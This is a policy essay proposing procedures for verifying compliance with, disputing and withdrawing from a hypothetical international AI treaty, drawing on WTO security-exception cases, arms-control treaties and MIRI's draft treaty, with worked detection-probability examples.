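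Governments that lose a WTO case can also avoid the consequences by appealing, because a ruling takes effect only after the members adopt it and an appeal delays adoption. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* explains that the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, until the body stopped functioning in December 2019. The United States then appealed each of its losses on the security exception, although the body had no judges to hear them. It did the same in 2026 after losing a case about clean energy subsidies (Naidu 2026, *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*).

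### A procedure for an AI agreement

The rules in the table are a proposal. No government has adopted them for AI, though several of the rules have models in existing treaties or published drafts.

| Step | Proposed rule | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure criteria | The parties agree in advance how badly a layer of monitoring must perform to count as failed, and a floor for all the layers together | The test-ban treaty's technical requirements for its stations |
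| Demonstration | The complaining state shows the flaw to cleared experts within ten days | The chemical convention's group of experts |
| Repair | The parties have 60 days to fix software and up to a year to fix hardware, with temporary monitoring meanwhile | The test-ban treaty's temporary arrangements when a station breaks down |
| Limited suspension | A party may stop only the duties that depend on the failed layer | No close model |
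| Notice | Monitoring and limits continue for 12 months after a party announces that it will leave | The MIRI draft's 12-month notice |
| Findings | The notice names the flaw and the remedy, and the experts publish what they found | The WTO panel's requirement to describe the interest at stake |

The parties should set the criteria for verification failure before a dispute arises, because afterward each would know which numbers favored it. For each layer of verification, they would need a measured chance of detecting a given violation, such as an undeclared training run above the agreed limit, within a given time. They would also need an agreed false alarm rate.

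A panel of nine experts might judge the demonstration, with three from each of the two parties and three from other countries whom both parties had accepted when they signed. If a finding needed six votes, a party would need the support of all three outside experts or of at least one expert from the other party. The panel would decide whether the flaw exists, how far it lowers the chance of detection and whether a proposed repair works. It would not rule on motive, which engineers are no better placed to judge than anyone else.

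A demonstration also helps a government that cannot reveal its sources. If its spies learned that a chip's attestation is easy to forge, its engineers can forge one on a test chip without mentioning the spies. Article XXI lets WTO members withhold any information whose disclosure they think would harm their security, and a state with intelligence agencies seems unlikely to sign an AI agreement without a similar right. The proposed rule preserves that right and requires only that the state show the flaw.

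The repair period follows the test-ban treaty fairly closely. When a monitoring station breaks down, the head of that treaty's organisation can set up temporary arrangements for up to a year, renewable for another, and must propose a permanent solution. This treats a gap in coverage as a maintenance problem, which it usually is. An AI agreement needs a much shorter limit for software failures.

A limited suspension should match the flaw the state has found. If a device leaks secrets, the state should be free to disconnect it until the leak is fixed. If a device misses violations, the state's worry is that the other side may be cheating. The state should then get more monitoring from the other layers, because lifting its own training limit would not address that worry. Russia's suspensions of the CFE Treaty and New START stopped all inspections and data exchanges at once, which went much further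 than their stated reasons required.

The last two steps would close the gap that the United States used in 2019, when it suspended the INF Treaty on the day it gave notice. No body could stop a state from leaving the AI agreement, but the state would remain bound by it for a year. The experts would publish their findings early in that year, while other governments could still respond.

### When a flaw is material

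Suppose the three layers in the earlier example are re-running samples of declared work, outside observation of data centres and hardware attestation, with chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively of detecting a given violation. If they fail independently, their combined chance is 0.94, which leaves the 6 per cent of violations missed in that example. Suppose also that the parties have agreed that the combined chance must not fall below 0.75.

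| Layers still working | Chance that all miss | Chance of detection | Material flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |
| Re-running and observation | 0.20 | 0.80 | No |
| Observation and attestation | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Re-running and attestation | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Observation only | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

Losing attestation, the best single layer, leaves 0.80, so the agreement could lose any one layer and stay above the floor. The flaw is real, but it is not material under the agreed rule.

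The result changes if the layers share a weakness. If the same secret keys sign the attestations and protect the records that inspectors need for re-running samples, someone who stole the keys could forge both. Only outside observation would be left, and detection would fall to 0.50, well below the floor. The experts would therefore have to find out what else a broken part supports before deciding whether the flaw was material.

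They will often be unsure whether anybody can exploit a weakness outside a laboratory. If p is the chance that a cheater can use the shared weakness, the chance of detection is

0.94 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p = 0.94 − 0.44p

Detection falls to the floor of 0.75 when p, the experts' estimate of the chance that a cheater could use the stolen keys, is about 0.43. If they put p at 20 per cent, detection is about 0.85 and the flaw is not material. If they put it at 50 per cent, detection is 0.72 and the flaw is material, even though nobody has caught a cheater using it.

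The same arithmetic shows how strong a temporary repair must be. If only observation is working, the agreement needs another independent method that would catch at least half of the violations observation misses. Extra inspections with a detection chance of 0.5 would bring the total back to 0.75. If the added method were weaker, the complaining state would still have a fair grievance.

### One complaint, two governments

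Suppose North and South, the neighbours from the earlier missile example, have signed such an agreement that uses the three layers above. North then announces that somebody can forge the attestations of South's chips, and calls the agreement unverifiable.

In the sincere version, North's analysts have found the shared weakness and fear that South is using it. North files a confidential complaint, and a week later its engineers take a chip of the type South uses and make it report that it is running an approved program while it runs a different one. They then use the same keys to forge the records used for re-running. The experts find that detection has fallen to 0.50 and that the flaw is material.

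The next day inspectors begin extra short-notice visits to data centres in both countries, which brings the chance of detection back to 0.75. Both governments stop relying on attestation, but their training limits stay in force. South's chip makers issue new, separate keys for attestations and records. On day 50 the experts try the forgery again and fail, and the extra visits end. North stays in the treaty because it wanted the monitoring to work.

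If South had refused both the visits and the new keys, the experts would have reported on day 60 that the flaw was real, material and unrepaired. North could then have given notice with that finding attached, and other governments would have had good reason to blame South.

In the pretextual version, North's laboratories have discovered a much better way to train AI models, and its cabinet wants to use it on a scale the agreement forbids. North makes the same announcement. This time the attestation keys protect only the attestations, and the records for re-running are safe. North's engineers carry out the forgery easily because the flaw is real, but the experts estimate the chance of detection at 0.80, above the floor.

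South offers new keys anyway and has them in place by day 30. North replies that it cannot trust keys from South's companies and that both countries should lift the training limit until they have designed a new system. The experts test the new keys and find they work. When North gives notice, the published finding is that the flaw was real but not material, and that it was repaired within a month. North can still leave after a year, but it cannot easily tell its allies that it left because of the keys. Until it leaves, the monitoring gives South a 0.94 chance of detecting a forbidden training run.

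North could have made a complaint that it did not have to demonstrate and the experts could not test, such as accusing South's inspectors of selling the plans of North's laboratories. The best available answer to that accusation is probably to offer inspectors from third countries and a log of everything they take away. If North refused those too, its refusal would be some evidence of its motives, but weaker evidence than refusing working keys, because Iraq's experience gives governments an honest reason to distrust inspectors.

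North could also accept every repair and file a new complaint each time. A record of past complaints would help the parties distinguish a government that made one real, material complaint in ten years from one that made nine in a year, all of which the experts found immaterial. The parties could charge the second government for the experts' time, as the chemical convention's Council can after an abusive inspection request.

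### Withdrawal terms in the AI drafts

MIRI's draft treaty has two main versions, a paper by Scher and colleagues and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a longer text for readers of the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both use the traditional exit clause, with 12 months' notice.

Neither draft requires the departing state to say which extraordinary events made it leave. The nuclear test-ban treaty does, and so did three of the four treaties that Russia and the United States left or suspended. The omission is odd because both drafts require a full explanation of the "Protective Actions" they allow against anyone about to build superintelligence, which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A state that takes one must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use it as a pretext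 for conquest or regime change. The drafters apparently did not foresee pretexts for leaving. A withdrawal notice that included a similar statement, with the conditions under which the state would stay, would give the experts most of what they need.

The drafts are much stricter about what happens after notice. During the 12 months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must move its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment out of the country into approved hands, or disable them permanently. After it leaves, it remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also mention harsher terms they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, or chips that stop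 working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

These terms make sense if, as the drafters believe, superintelligence would kill everyone. A state that leaves in good faith would then be as dangerous as one that leaves on a pretext, and telling them apart would be of little use. A government that regards AI as powerful but survivable would see the terms differently, because it would have to give up an industry to leave, and a flat penalty like that can trap a sincere state. The switches would also create a new and reasonable complaint, that a foreign government could turn off the country's computers by mistake or in a crisis.

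The two versions differ on who decides a dispute. Both give an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, after which the Executive Council can take it up. In the paper, the Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs consensus. Neither country could therefore get an inspection of the other's site, or presumably an adverse finding, without the other's agreement. In the book, the Council has 15 members and a majority can approve an inspection. The Council could then order an inspection over the accused country's objection, but the two superpowers would have to accept being outvoted, which seems less likely than their accepting the paper's arrangement.

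Article VII of the book version makes a monitoring failure tighten the limits, where it would usually loosen them. If the treaty's agency decides that it cannot adequately verify what some AI hardware is doing, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors check that it stays off. North could gain no freedom by proving a flaw in its own monitoring, and South would have an urgent reason to repair chips that it could not use.

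But North could then complain about South's monitoring in order to shut down South's data centres. The agency would have to judge the complaint before any shutdown, which gives some protection, and the test-ban treaty's penalties for abusive requests would add more. A milder rule might require hardware to be switched off only when detection falls below the agreed floor and temporary inspections cannot raise it again. In the example, South's chips would stay on, because extra inspections brought detection back to 0.75.

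### Objections

Powerful states may refuse to let anyone review their reasons. In March 2026 the United States proposed that a WTO panel should only note that a member had invoked the security exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the proposal, which calls litigation over essential security "futile" because no ruling will change a government's view of what it needs. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the United States as largely alone in taking such a hard line. But Russia took a similar position in the transit case, and US participation would matter more to an AI agreement than almost any other country's.

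Under the proposed procedure, the experts would have less power than a WTO panel. They would decide whether keys can be forged, not whether North's security interests are essential, and they could not order North to stay in the treaty. American officials might accept this because their own engineers would take part, or they might refuse on principle because they see it as the beginning of the kind of review they have resisted for years.

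In that case, the Biden administration's proposal of December 2024 offers a fallback. It would have let each government judge its own security needs, while a country that lost trade as a result could ask for help working out fair compensation. Under such a rule in an AI agreement, North could disconnect a monitoring device without giving reasons, and South could then disconnect a similar one. This works for small steps, but not when North abandons its training limit, because South's equivalent step is to abandon its own, which ends the agreement.

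The WTO also shows how a dispute can become mainly about how a measure is classified. Trading partners may retaliate against temporary protection if they get no compensation, but they may not retaliate against security measures. China retaliated against the American metal tariffs, arguing that they were temporary protection. In August 2023 a panel ruled that the tariffs came under the security exception, so the rules on compensation did not apply and China's retaliation was illegal. Earlier panels had ruled that the exception did not justify the same tariffs. CSIS expected both countries' tariffs to remain, with each ruling stuck on appeal. An AI agreement that was easiest to leave over a monitoring failure would invite the same kind of dispute. The published findings are meant to limit such disputes, but they need a body that no single government can shut down. The parties could name the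 experts and their substitutes when they sign and pay several years' costs in advance.

Strict exit rules may also keep states from joining at all. This is a serious problem for the MIRI terms because the countries that would have to give up the most chips are the ones whose membership matters most. It is less of a problem for a procedure that leaves the right to withdraw intact. Loose exit terms are not enough to bring states in, since the test-ban treaty has an ordinary exit clause and has still not entered into force after thirty years. The demonstration could also deter states, because a government that knows how to forge attestations may be using the method to spy on a third country and would not want South's experts to watch.

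Parties could exploit any fixed floor. South could switch off attestation deliberately, leave detection at 0.80 and point out that the flaw was immaterial. The agreement would therefore have to treat deliberate interference as a violation whatever its effect on the total. North could instead persuade the experts that outside observation detects 30 per cent of violations rather than 50. The loss of attestation would then leave detection at 0.72 instead of 0.80, and the flaw would count as material, as it would for any estimate below 37.5 per cent. Since these chances are hard to measure, a dispute over a few percentage points is likely, and the parties should agree on the estimates through joint tests before anyone has a reason to change them. Negotiators who dislike the agreement could also insist on a floor so high that ordinary faults would breach it every month.

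The most troubling case is a sincere state that follows the procedure and loses. If a lead in AI is only about six months, a 60-day repair period would use up a third of it, and a 12-month notice period would be twice as long as the lead. If South really was cheating, it could finish before North was free to respond. Any repair period carries some of this risk, but two changes would reduce it. First, temporary inspections should begin as soon as the experts confirm the flaw, without waiting for a political vote. The book version of the MIRI draft already lets the agency's head change some limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, though the Council must approve the change within 30 days. Second, if the experts find a material flaw that the other side refuses to repair, the notice period should shrink to perhaps 30 days.

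If the treaty allowed short notice for justified exits, a government looking for a pretext would have a reason to provoke the other side into refusing a repair. North could demand a repair that exposed South's military computers, then cite South's refusal as grounds for leaving. The experts would have to judge whether South could have repaired the flaw less intrusively, and the three outsiders would probably decide the vote.
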